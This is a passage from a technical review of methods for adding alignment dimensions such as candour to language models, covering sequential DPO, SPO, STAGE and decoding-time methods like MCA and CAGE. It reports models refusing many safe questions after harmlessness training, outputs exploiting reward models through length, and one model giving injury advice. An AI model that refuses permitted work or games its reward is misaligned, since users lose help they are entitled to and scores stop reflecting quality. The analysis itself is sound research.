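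$$G = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\tilde G}{\lVert \tilde G\rVert},\qquad \tilde G=\sum_i \min(p_i,w_i)\,g_i$$

The constant $c$ sets the length of the correction relative to the ordinary step, so at $c=0.4$ the correction is 40 per cent as long. The minimum stops a minor dimension from dominating the correction. Suppose the shop gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and candour 0.2, but the correction weights come out at 0.4 and 0.6. RACO cuts candour's correction weight to 0.2, so its share of the correction falls from 60 per cent to a third. But if the correction puts all its weight on candour, cutting that weight changes nothing, because the formula rescales the correction to the same length.

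RACO can't resolve a conflict within a single pair, because the two updates are in opposite directions. Any joint improvement has to come from other pairs in the batch. In the main summarisation test, the higher-quality summary was the less concise one in 60 per cent of 92,858 examples, which left 40 per cent from which RACO could improve both.

With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ability to rank summaries by quality, but only RACO also improved its ranking by conciseness. In a separate safety test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those from two other methods on four models. RACO won all eight comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, with win rates from 53 to 77 per cent, and five of eight when the weights were equal. With most of the weight on harmlessness, it lost at least three of the eight. Chen and colleagues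 say this is expected because the judge's instructions put harmlessness first, and RACO gives up a little harmlessness for more helpfulness.

These results make RACO worth trying when both labels come from the same pairs and an ordinary weighted loss keeps making one dimension worse. The best value of $c$ ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 across models, so a developer has to tune it as well as the weights.

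### Forgetting when the new pairs come afterwards

In sequential DPO, the model finishes training on one dimension before it starts on the next. The second stage's loss contains no preference pairs for the first dimension, so it doesn't directly reward the quality learned in the first stage. The reference model partly protects that quality if it's a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first stage, because DPO then penalises distance from a model that has the quality. Using the original model as the reference would pull the trained model back towards its behaviour before either stage.

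Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an artificial test in *Sequential Preference Optimization* to show that this protection can be far too weak. They created four dimensions, each represented by a special marker in the text, and the response with the right marker was preferred. Other markers appeared at random with 10 per cent probability. The ideal model would include all four markers. They trained on the dimensions one after another, using either plain DPO or their own method, SPO. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained each marker.

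| Training | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 10.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 99.7 | 0 |
| SPO | 98.0 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 83.3 | 50.3 |

After plain DPO, the model had almost completely lost the first three markers. The later labels didn't penalise them, so removing conflicting pairs would not have solved the problem. More likely, most responses in each new stage lacked the earlier markers, and the model learned to write similar text. The shop could have the same problem if its candour pairs were all short and contained no practical advice, even if no label penalised advice.

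The simplest precaution is to mix some old pairs into the new stage. Xu and colleagues mixed harmlessness data into a helpfulness stage, which prevented more than half of the loss in harmlessness but reduced the gain in helpfulness. In the sampling tests by Huang and colleagues, mixing also protected helpfulness better than training in sequence did.

### How SPO keeps the earlier dimension

SPO is designed for later stages that don't reuse the old pairs. Its first stage is ordinary DPO. The second stage aims for the highest reward on the new dimension while keeping the old reward above a threshold and staying close to the first-stage model. Lou and colleagues derive a loss that needs no separate reward model, because the change during stage one already measures the old reward. For each new pair, let $\Delta_1$ be the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios after stage one,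 and let $\Delta_2$ be the gap that has developed since stage two began:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_2-\alpha\Delta_1)\big)\big]$$

The labels come from the new dimension, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the old one gets. When both dimensions prefer the same response, $\Delta_1$ is positive and the loss is higher, so the model learns more from the pair than it does when they disagree.

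For the question about chain life, suppose helpfulness training favoured A over B by a log-ratio gap of 20, and C over A by the same amount. Candour training ranks both B and C above A. The table shows the weight of each pair's update at the start of stage two, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Candour pair | $\Delta_1$ | Plain DPO | SPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | SPO, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A (conflict) | −20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
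| C over A (agreement) | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Lou and colleagues used $\alpha=0.1$, a fairly light adjustment in this example. Zhang and colleagues weighted pairs similarly, but estimated the other dimensions with separate reward models.

Each added stage slightly reduces the weight of older dimensions. At $\alpha=0.1$, the most recent dimension has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081. The shop can save the log-ratios from earlier stages so it doesn't have to rerun the old models.

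SPO can preserve a quality only if it differs between the two responses in the new pairs. If the two responses in every candour pair are equally helpful, every $\Delta_1$ may be close to zero, which would make the loss nearly the same as ordinary DPO's. The method also relies on the first-stage model's scores for responses that may not have been in its training data.

In their main experiment, Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. They made the second stage harder by adding refusals as the harmless responses. Against plain sequential DPO, the 7-billion-parameter SPO model won 78.0 and 81.5 per cent of the time on two helpfulness tests, but only 40.5 and 41.9 per cent on two harmlessness tests. It therefore retained more helpfulness from the first stage but learned less harmlessness in the second. The 13-billion-parameter version won on all four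 tests. Plain DPO had led the larger model to give very simple, harmless answers, which a judge could mark down even on the harmlessness tests.

Refusals of safe questions were an early sign of the problem. After one pass through the harmlessness data, the plain 7-billion-parameter model refused 62.5 per cent of 200 safe questions, and after five passes it still refused 46.0 per cent. The SPO model refused none. In the shop example, the equivalent sign would be an assistant that starts to hedge when customers ask about opening hours.

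The gains were smaller when Lou and colleagues trained on a real dataset, HelpSteer2, using its labels for four dimensions in sequence: helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity.

| Dimension | SPO's win rate against plain sequential DPO (%) | Against four DPO models merged into one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 57.3 | 66.2 |
| Correctness | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Coherence | 57.6 | 73.5 |
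| Verbosity | 49.4 | 53.3 |

SPO did slightly better on the three earlier dimensions and about equally well on the last. The gap may be small because the first three overlap, so training on correctness or coherence also helps preserve helpfulness.

The experiments give good evidence that SPO forgets less than plain sequential DPO, but they don't show that it beats mixing. Their DPO-Mix baseline combined both dimensions into one label that put harmlessness first, whereas the shop would train on the two sets of labels side by side. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, SPO clearly beat DPO on average for Mistral but only barely for Llama-3.

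### STAGE: letting dimensions enter and stay

STAGE, published by Tong and colleagues in August 2026, adds dimensions one at a time but keeps every earlier one active. The model being trained writes new responses, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores them on 15 dimensions. PPO then trains the first model on a weighted total of the active scores. STAGE doesn't use DPO or fixed pairs.

First, a short trial of 50 training steps with all 15 dimensions decides their order. STAGE measures how much each score rises and how much it fluctuates, then rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1 across the dimensions. The difficulty of dimension $i$ is

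$$d_i=\tfrac12(1-\text{gain}_i)+\tfrac12\,\text{volatility}_i$$

If candour has a rescaled gain of 0.2 and a volatility of 0.6, its difficulty is 0.7. The hardest dimensions enter first. In the paper's trial, these were creativity, reasoning quality and numerical sensitivity. Candour was in the middle group, while helpfulness and ethical compliance were among the easiest. A developer may not want to leave safety until late, because a model that trains on everything else first could learn harmful behaviour that later training has to remove.

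Two *stability gates* control when the next dimension is added. The first limits how far each active dimension's latest average score can fall below its best average in the current stage. The second limits the sum of these shortfalls over recent batches. Suppose the best candour score so far is 0.70 and the last three batches scored 0.67, 0.68 and 0.69. The latest shortfall is 0.01, which passes a limit of 0.02, but the total is 0.06, which fails a limit of 0.05. If the gates stay closed too long, a *patience budget* of 100 steps allows the next dimension to be added anyway.

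These gates detect recent falls in a score, but they don't show whether the model has finished learning. If a score reaches a new high in every batch, its shortfall is zero even though the model is still improving. Taken literally, the formulas would open both gates after the first batch of a stage, because that batch is the best so far. New implementations of the method should therefore set a minimum length for each stage.

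Within a stage, *adaptive weights* give more influence to the dimensions on which a response scores badly. Each weight is proportional to $e^{1-r}$, where $r$ is the response's score on that dimension, from 0 to 1. With two active dimensions, a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for candour gets weights of 33 and 67 per cent. The effect is weaker with many dimensions. If a response scores 0 on one of 15 dimensions and 1 on the others, that dimension gets 16 per cent of the weight, compared with 6.7 per cent under equal weights.

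### What STAGE's results support

Tong and colleagues tested the final models on 16 benchmark measures covering misinformation, toxicity, privacy, helpfulness, truthfulness and general preference. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-chat as the grader. The table gives the unweighted averages.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.78 | 52.38 |
| SPO, adapted | 6.63 | 23.05 |
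| Curry-DPO, adapted | 36.38 | 56.58 |
| Reward Consistency Sampling, adapted | 38.58 | 57.01 |
| PPO on equally weighted scores | 39.18 | 56.71 |
| PPO on one overall score | 39.32 | 57.59 |
| STAGE | 44.81 | 62.93 |

STAGE beat the best alternative by 5.49 points on the smaller model and 5.34 on the larger one. But nearly all of the lead comes from two parts of OR-Bench, which tests whether models handle toxic requests properly and still answer harmless ones that look dangerous. Without those two measures, STAGE averages 40.3 on the smaller model, slightly behind PPO with one overall score at 40.7, and leads by 60.6 to 59.4 on the larger model. The OR-Bench gains are very large and would matter to a developer who wants to avoid needless refusals, but they don't show a broad improvement across the benchmarks.

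The comparison with the other methods is also rough, because Tong and colleagues changed them to fit the same data budget. Their version of SPO divided the data into 15 parts by source, rather than by dimension, and trained on each in turn. This schedule made the model score far below the untrained model, but that result is little evidence about SPO as Lou and colleagues designed it. The adapted version of Reward Consistency Sampling always preferred a response from the 235-billion-parameter model to one from the model in training, which removes the consistency check that defines the method.

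In STAGE's tests of its own parts, adding both gates to adaptive weights raises the average score by about 1 point, from 41.25 to 42.22, and then adding the order from the trial raises it by 2.6, to 44.81. The paper reports an average of 38.13 for adaptive weights alone, which would put the gain from the gates at about 4 points, but the 16 scores it lists for that setting average 41.25. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of 1 point could easily be noise.

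The average score rose with longer patience, from 42.47 with a limit of 15 steps to 44.50 with 30 and 45.23 with 100, this time with the Qwen3 model as the grader. STAGE also stayed in first place when the main comparison on the smaller model was repeated with this grader. No people graded the answers, and although the Qwen3 model's scores had a correlation of 0.998 with GPT-5-chat's, almost any two sensible graders would correlate strongly because scores ranged from near 0 to about 90 across benchmarks.

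The paper doesn't measure how much the model's performance on each old dimension drops when a new one is added, although preventing that loss is the main reason to keep old dimensions active. It also leaves to future work a run that applies adaptive weights to all 15 dimensions from the start. Without that run, developers can't tell how much they gain by adding dimensions gradually. Gradual addition still makes sense for a long list of dimensions that can be scored automatically. A team adding one dimension with a fixed set of preference pairs can get the same main protection against losing old dimensions by mixing in old data.

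### Ordering pairs by difficulty

Curry-DPO orders the preference pairs instead of the dimensions. In *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) make several pairs for each prompt and train on the easiest first. With four ranked responses, they pair the best with the worst, then with the third best, then with the second best. Training has three stages, and the model from each stage becomes the reference for the next.

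Kumar and colleagues point out that this compares difficulty only within a prompt. An easy pair about brake safety may be harder than any pair about tyre pressure. They instead measure how closely the model's own answer resembles each response in a pair. A pair is easy if the model's answer is closer to the chosen response. Within each stage, the model trains on a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. If the pool starts with a tenth of the pairs, it contains 71 per cent of them halfway through the stage.

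In tests on three models with their safety training removed, this method cut the rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompts by 13.6 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO, and the rate of successful jailbreaks by 16.5 points. Each model had three training runs, so these averages are more reliable than single-run results. The tests covered only one dimension, so they support starting with easy candour pairs but don't show that the order protects helpfulness.

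A pair can look hard because the two responses are nearly equal or because someone marked the wrong one as better. A curriculum leaves those pairs until the end of training, when they can do the most damage. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) suggests using hard pairs for supervised training instead of discarding them. For the shop, this would mean teaching the model to reproduce the better answer without pushing it away from one that is almost as good.

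### Two supervised stages on the best examples

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and leaves out preference pairs. Reward models score every response in a dataset, and the method keeps those on the Pareto front. Among the chain answers, only C qualifies. If that leaves too few examples, the method finds the next front among the remaining responses and adds it. Here, that front would contain both A and B, so a shop that copied this step would need a minimum candour score to keep A out.

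The developer then chooses how much each dimension matters. For each choice, the method takes the 100 examples whose scores best match it and trains a model to reproduce them. Training runs for 200 steps of eight examples, so the model sees each example 16 times and could easily overfit. To reduce this risk, a second stage uses 50 examples written by the newly trained models, again selected from near the front.

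On helpfulness and harmlessness, ParetoHqD achieved better combinations of rewards than five other methods. It used 56 hours of GPU time, while the next fastest method used 132. Only 7.0 per cent of its answers were extremely short or kept repeating a phrase, compared with 14 to 50 per cent for the others. Its small dataset probably explains most of this difference, since supervised training on 100 examples selected by a simple weighted score gave a rate of 6.7 per cent, compared with 35.7 per cent for ordinary supervised training.

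ParetoHqD trains a separate model for each set of weights, 11 in the main tests, whereas CPO uses one model with different tags. ParetoHqD suits a developer who needs a few fixed versions and has reliable scores but little computing power. The shop could also use ParetoHqD's first stage as a warm-up before DPO, by training briefly on answers like C.

### Which schedule fits

The choice depends mostly on whether the old pairs are still available and how many dimensions the developer wants to add.

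| Schedule | When it fits | Sign that it's failing |
|---|---|---|
| Mix old and new pairs | The old pairs are available and their labels are sound | Candour barely improves while helpfulness keeps rising |
| Plain DPO on the new pairs | The new set is small and losing some of an old quality is acceptable | The model ranks fewer held-out helpfulness pairs correctly, or hedges on settled questions |
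| SPO | The old pairs are gone, but the earlier models remain | Helpfulness still falls, or candour stops improving because $\alpha$ is too high |
| Add dimensions and keep them active (STAGE) | There are many dimensions with automatic scores | An old score drops after a new dimension enters and doesn't recover |
| Mix with gradient correction (RACO) | Each pair has labels on both dimensions, and a weighted loss keeps hurting one | The dimension with the smaller weight improves at the expense of the main one |
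| Easy pairs first (Curry-DPO) | The labels are reliable and the pairs vary in difficulty | Accuracy on easy pairs falls during the hard stage |
| Supervised stages (ParetoHqD) | A few excellent examples exist for each version of the model | Answers become repetitive or very short |

The shop's assistant has already learned from the 60,000 old pairs, so the shop doesn't need to train on all of them again. It could combine the 6,000 candour pairs with 6,000 old ones, after replacing any old pairs that reward overconfidence, and use the current assistant as the reference model. This gives candour half the weight without repeating any pairs. If accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs starts to fall, the shop should go back to the last good checkpoint and add more old pairs. If helpfulness holds but candour barely improves, the shop should look for remaining old pairs that favour less candid answers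 before raising candour's weight.

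## Adding a dimension at decoding time

A developer can also favour a new quality without training the model, by changing how it picks its words. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then takes the most probable token (*greedy decoding*) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A *decoding-time method* adjusts the probabilities just before that choice, without changing the model's weights. These methods shape the answers that customers read, whereas ICON² adjusted a model's activations to write training pairs.

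Suppose the bicycle shop's assistant has begun its answer about the chain with "It will". The next word could be "probably" or "certainly", and a small change in their probabilities can determine whether the answer is candid. It is hard to know which words to favour at each point in each answer.

### How MCA finds its two prompts

Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, get this information from the model itself, by running it under two opposed instructions. Their method is called MCA (Multi-objective Contrastive Alignment). An *expert prompt* asks for the quality, an *adversarial prompt* asks for its opposite, and the difference between the model's predictions under the two prompts indicates which tokens to favour. MCA derives the prompts from scored examples:

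1. Sample four responses to a user's question and score them with a reward model for the chosen dimension.
2. Show a language model the two best responses and ask for another. Do the same with the two worst.
3. Score the new responses, then keep the two highest and the two lowest. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to three rounds.
4. Do this for a handful of questions and pick the two with the widest gap between their best and worst responses.
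5. Give a language model those extreme responses and ask for an instruction that would encourage the better ones, and another that would encourage the worse ones.

In the experiments, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the extra responses. For a question about investing in a pension plan, the best helpfulness score rose from 3.44 to 6.54 and the worst fell from 0.93 to −0.51. The best response also grew from a short paragraph into a long list. Across the questions, helpfulness scores became much more closely correlated with length over the rounds. Fu and colleagues stopped after three rounds because they suspected the responses were starting to exploit the reward model.

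The resulting prompts are short lists of rules that anyone can read, which is an advantage over a change to the weights. Readers can also see what each dimension has come to include. The expert prompt for harmlessness forbids giving advice on crime and disclosing private information, but it also includes a rule to ask for more details when unsure instead of making up an answer, which is a matter of candour. Developers who wanted separate controls for harmlessness and candour would have to move that rule out of the harmlessness prompt.

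### One step of the contrast

At each token, MCA runs the model once under each prompt and divides the two probabilities. With $x$ for the question, $y_{<t}$ for the text so far, $z^+$ for the expert prompt and $z^-$ for the adversarial one, the ratio for a candidate token $y_t$ is

$$\rho(y_t)=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,z^+,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,z^-,y_{<t})}$$

The new probability of each token is its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. If "probably" and "certainly" are the only candidates, one step might look like this:

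| Token | Expert prompt | Adversarial prompt | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| certainly | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

With the expert prompt alone, the probability of "probably" would be 0.5 out of 0.8, or about 63 per cent. Dividing by the adversarial probability raises this to 83 per cent, because the opposite instruction makes "certainly" more likely.

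The ratio doesn't depend on how likely a token is overall, so it can give rare tokens too much weight. A nonsense word with a probability of 0.0001 under the expert prompt and 0.00001 under the adversarial one has a ratio of 10, so it would take 77 per cent of the total. MCA therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the expert prompt is more than $\alpha$ times that of the most likely token. Fu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so the cut-off in the example is 0.05, which excludes the nonsense word and keeps the other two tokens.

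This filter may be too weak for candour. Suppose a customer asks which way to turn the left pedal to remove it. "Clockwise" has a probability of 0.9 under both prompts, while "Probably" has 0.1 under the expert prompt and 0.02 under the adversarial one. Dividing the expert probability by the adversarial one gives ratios of 1 and 5. "Probably" just passes the cut-off of 0.09 and ends up with a probability of 83 per cent, although the expert prompt alone favoured the plain answer by nine to one. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 would fix this case without affecting the one about the chain. The shop should also add the rule for settled questions to its expert prompt to discourage needless hedges.

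### Weighting several dimensions

To combine dimensions, MCA gives each one a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the ratios:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)\;\propto\;\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i(y_t)$$

Suppose the candour ratios are 2.5 for "probably" and 0.5 for "certainly", as before, and the helpfulness ratios are 0.8 for "probably" and 1.6 for "certainly". With equal weights, the averages are 1.65 and 1.05, so "probably" has a 61 per cent chance of being chosen. If candour's weight falls to 0.2, the averages are 1.14 and 1.38, and "certainly" becomes slightly more likely than "probably". The shop can change the weights for each customer without retraining.

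Averaging lets a high ratio on one dimension outweigh a very low ratio on another. At equal weights, a token with ratios of 10 and 0.1 averages 5.05 and beats a token with a ratio of 2 on both. This is a poor way to resolve a conflict between helpfulness and candour, because the shop would want the second token.

For the tests on HH-RLHF, Fu and colleagues also used one joint adversarial prompt for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with instructions to give bare-minimum answers, encourage crimes and use a monotone voice. Every dimension's ratio then has the same denominator, so increasing the weight on harmlessness still pushes the model away from short or dull answers. The joint prompt also reduces computation, since three dimensions need four runs of the model per token instead of the six needed with separate adversarial prompts.

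### MCA's results and who scored them

Fu and colleagues first applied MCA to one dimension at a time. The table gives the average rewards on HH-RLHF for Llama-2-7B before any training, after supervised tuning on the chosen responses, and after PPO.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.47 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Base with MCA | 1.03 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Supervised tuning | 1.35 | −0.55 | 0.40 |
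| Supervised tuning with MCA | 1.79 | −0.50 | 0.65 |
| PPO | 2.68 | 2.77 | 2.73 |
| PPO with MCA | 2.86 | 2.80 | 2.83 |

MCA gave the base model a higher average than supervised tuning did, mainly because supervised tuning lowered harmlessness. But PPO raised the base model's average about seven times as much as MCA did. With Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, MCA raised the base model's average from 0.45 to 0.78, slightly above PPO's 0.72. The gap between training and prompting therefore depends heavily on the model. On the SafeRLHF data, adding MCA to the Llama model trained with PPO barely changed the average (1.30 against 1.29) and lowered helpfulness from 2.18 to 2.05.

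MCA ran separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and each PPO row averages two models, one tuned for each dimension, so the averages don't describe any single assistant. A user who wanted both qualities in the same answer might get less of each.

On HH-RLHF, the scores came from two public reward models built on GPT-2, which pick the better response in 73 and 74 per cent of pairs. A third public model scored humour. For SafeRLHF, Fu and colleagues trained two similar reward models. MCA also needs a reward model to rank the sampled responses, and Fu and colleagues name only one for each dimension, so they apparently used the same models to develop the prompts and to score the results. That makes it hard to tell better answers from answers with features the reward model scores highly, such as length. The risk is smaller than in PPO, because the reward model influences MCA only through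 a few written rules, but an independent judge would have been a much better test.

Fu and colleagues ran two ablations with Phi-2. One replaced the derived prompts with a single word for each quality, and the other removed the adversarial prompt and combined only the expert ones. Both did worse than MCA, and the Pareto front without the adversarial prompt lay entirely inside MCA's. These results support both searching for good prompts and contrasting expert prompts with adversarial ones.

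### Humour as a third dimension

The experiment closest to adding a missing quality used humour as a third dimension alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. With all three active, MCA raised all three rewards for Phi-2, both before and after supervised tuning. Supervised tuning alone mostly improved one dimension while lowering the other two. The results appear only as charts scaled from 0 to 1, so the size of the gains is unclear.

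The experiment is also a weaker test of adding a dimension than it looks. Its joint adversarial prompt already covered humour, so the experiment did not add humour to a finished system with two dimensions. The expert prompt for humour also opens with the same instruction as the harmlessness prompt, to give safe and harmless answers, which may explain some of the gain in harmlessness. A cleaner test would keep the two older pairs of prompts unchanged, add a pair that mentions only humour, and measure how the scores on the older dimensions changed.

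Examples with two dimensions show how the control can fail. When a user asked how to hurt someone with an ice pick, a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness made Llama-2-7B reply only "Hi there." The reward model gave this reply a high harmlessness score of 1.91. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, Llama-2-7B gave advice on causing injury. Even with 0.9 on harmlessness, a tuned Phi-2 offered a general location when a user asked for a baseball player's home address.

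### Combining models tuned for single objectives

Multi-objective decoding (MOD) replaces the prompts with trained models. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with one model for each objective, all tuned from the same reference model, and multiply their probabilities at each token:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

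This is the same as taking a weighted average of the models' logits. The rule follows from the DPO formula, in which the reward for objective $i$ is $\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a prompt-only term. Adding the rewards in the chosen proportions and solving for the best model gives

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\prod_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{w_i}=\;\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$$

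The reference model cancels because the weights add up to 1. The resulting rule is exact only for whole responses and perfectly trained models. Since nobody can compare every possible response, MOD applies the rule greedily, one token at a time.

Suppose the shop has a candour model that gives "probably" 0.5 and "certainly" 0.3, and a helpfulness model that gives them 0.2 and 0.6. At equal weights, "probably" scores $\sqrt{0.5\times0.2}=0.32$ and "certainly" scores $\sqrt{0.3\times0.6}=0.42$, so the assistant writes "certainly". It switches to "probably" once candour's weight exceeds about 0.68. Because the scores are multiplied, a token with near-zero probability under one model scores badly even if the other gives it a high probability. This suits conflicting dimensions better than MCA's average does.

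On a dialogue task with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, MOD achieved an overall reward 12.8 per cent higher than a single model made by averaging the three models' parameters. MOD did not always match models retrained for each weighting of the objectives. Shi and colleagues also combined three models of different sizes, tuned for safety, coding and general preferences. Their best mixture reduced toxic answers to nearly zero on ToxiGen, a test of hateful text, and improved three coding and reasoning scores by 8 to 33 per cent.

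The models must share a tokenizer, so that they divide text into the same tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture. The developer has to keep all of them in memory, though they take up less if each is a small set of added parameters, called an *adapter*, on a shared base model. A model's weight in the combination can also be negative, as long as the weights total 1. A shop with a model tuned for overconfident answers could give it a negative weight to make the assistant less overconfident.

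### Guidance from token-level rewards

MOD needs a full assistant for each objective. GenARM, another method from 2024, keeps one assistant frozen and guides it with reward models that score each token. It trains each *autoregressive reward model* on preference pairs. This is a language model whose probability for the next token serves as that token's reward. An ordinary reward model can't easily score each token because it is trained on complete responses and may score partial ones inaccurately.

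*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares decoding-time methods and describes the rule as adding each reward model's logits, multiplied by a weight, to the assistant's. Suppose the assistant gives "probably" a probability of 0.2 and "certainly" 0.6, while a candour reward model gives them 0.8 and 0.1. With a candour weight of 1, their scores are 0.16 and 0.06. With a weight of 0.5, they are 0.18 and 0.19, so "certainly" still scores slightly higher.

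The reward models can be much smaller than the assistant. Chen and colleagues guided a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. In their safety experiment, each reward model took 1.6 hours to train on one GPU. A team adding candour would train one more reward model without retraining the others.

Chen and colleagues' own method, CAGE, was published in May 2026 and uses the same reward models but combines them through a game. The idea comes from economics, where several parties offer incentives to one agent whose decision affects them all. Here the agent is the assistant and each party is a dimension. Let $\pi_0$ be the assistant's original probabilities over its 50 most likely tokens and $Y$ the total incentive on each token. The new probabilities are

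$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y_t)\,e^{Y(y_t)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the assistant holds to its original probabilities. At the paper's setting of 0.1, an incentive of only 0.11 on "probably" is enough to make it as likely as "certainly" when they start at 0.2 and 0.6.

The incentives come from a calculation repeated at every token. For one dimension at a time, the algorithm holds the others fixed and finds the incentives that maximise

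$$\sum_{y_t}\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)\,\big(w_j q_j(y_t)-b_j(y_t)\big)$$

where $q_j$ is the dimension's reward for a token and $b_j$ is the incentive it places there, between 0 and $w_jq_j$. Higher incentives make valuable tokens more likely but count as a cost. There is little to gain from paying for a token that the assistant would choose anyway, or that another dimension already supports. The algorithm goes round the dimensions until the incentives stop changing.

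Chen and colleagues present this as an alternative to combining the dimensions into one score, but they also prove that the outcome maximises a single score. That score is the ordinary weighted reward minus two penalties, one for moving away from the assistant's original probabilities and one for making any candidate much less likely. Both penalties grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. Adding candour to helpfulness and harmlessness would therefore make them one and a half times as large and, other things being equal, keep the assistant closer to its original behaviour.

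### Evidence for CAGE

The main comparison used Alpaca-7B and 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the dimensions. *Hypervolume* measures the region of outcomes that a method's Pareto front matches or beats, so a larger value is better. The preference match multiplies the rewards by the requested weights and averages the results. PARM is a version of GenARM with a single reward model that takes the weights as input.

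| Method | Hypervolume | Preference match | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114.05 | 0.513 | Not reported |
| GenARM | 110.66 | 0.506 | 22.3 |
| PARM | 102.64 | 0.502 | 14.3 |
| CAGE | 261.26 | 0.795 | 67.0 |

Chen and colleagues report a hypervolume gain of more than 200 per cent, but the gain calculated from their figures is 129 per cent over MOD and at most 155 per cent over the others. That lead is still large, but it shrank to 36 per cent over GenARM when the same reward models guided a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model. On a dialogue task with humour as a third dimension, it nearly disappeared, with a hypervolume of 7.26 against GenARM's 7.17 and a preference match of 0.723 against 0.684. GenARM did better when the weights covered only harmlessness and humour.

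Part of CAGE's lead may come from stronger guidance rather than the game. CAGE divides its incentives by 0.1, multiplying their effect by ten, while GenARM adds its reward models' logits at their plain weights. When Chen and colleagues raised $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.4, hypervolume fell from 271 to 219. The paper doesn't test adding the weighted rewards at CAGE's strength without the game, so the game's contribution is unknown. As with MCA, reward models supplied all the scores.

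The delay matters more for a live assistant than for a benchmark. A customer would wait 67 seconds for an answer that GenARM could produce in 22. Chen and colleagues expect that reusing earlier solutions could make the calculation much faster.

### The signal for the new dimension

Chen and colleagues call CAGE training-free, and MCA trains no part of the assistant either. Neither can work out what candour is without help. Each method needs information about the new dimension from somewhere:

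| Method | What the shop needs for candour | Runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| MCA | A reward model or judge to rank sampled answers, and the two prompts derived from them | One for each distinct prompt |
| MOD | A model tuned for candour, and the pairs or reward model to tune it | One for each tuned model |
| GenARM | A token-level reward model, trained on candour pairs | One for the assistant and one for each reward model |
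| CAGE | The same reward model as GenARM | The same, plus the calculation of incentives |

With MOD, GenARM or CAGE, the shop wouldn't have to retrain the assistant, but it would still have to build the dataset by writing prompts, generating responses and labeling pairs.

The signal for some qualities is easier to obtain. *DeAL* (2025), which the published version of Fu and colleagues' paper names as the work closest to MCA, treats decoding as a search guided by any reward function the developer supplies. That function can be an ordinary program that checks for keywords or length. Such a program could limit the shop's answers to 30 words, but it couldn't check whether "certainly" was justified. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method, Linear Alignment, that gets its signal from a written principle by comparing the model's output with and without it. The calculation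 is reliable only for small changes, so a principle that alters the answer too much can produce poor results.

MCA is the easiest of the four methods for the shop to try, because the shop's judge has already scored eight answers to each prompt for candour. The shop can take the prompts with the widest gaps in score, derive the expert and adversarial instructions from their best and worst answers, and test several weights on held-out questions. It needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it can't use a service that returns only finished text. The judge also has to be reliable. If it scores answers as candid because they sound assertive, the expert instructions will probably favour assertiveness, and the contrast will then amplify that mistake in every answer.

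## Choosing between new data, merged models and decoding-time control

The bicycle shop could make its assistant more candid by training on new pairs, by combining the weights of separately trained models, or by adjusting each answer as the assistant writes it. Huang and colleagues compared all three approaches. Every method started from the same Llama-3 model and aimed for both harmlessness and helpfulness.

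| Method | Route | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 46.7 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| DPO | Training on mixed pairs | 56.2 | 71.1 | 63.60 |
| DPO-Soups | Averaging the weights of two DPO models | 60.4 | 67.3 | 63.85 |
| MOD | Combining two models at each token | 67.3 | 68.3 | 67.81 |
| MODPO | Training, with the other dimension's reward added to the DPO margin | 69.4 | 75.0 | 72.23 |
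| MO-ODPO | Training on new responses, with weights in the prompt | 95.0 | 69.1 | 82.03 |
| RSDPO-W | Training on new responses, paired by reward | 94.0 | 70.1 | 82.04 |
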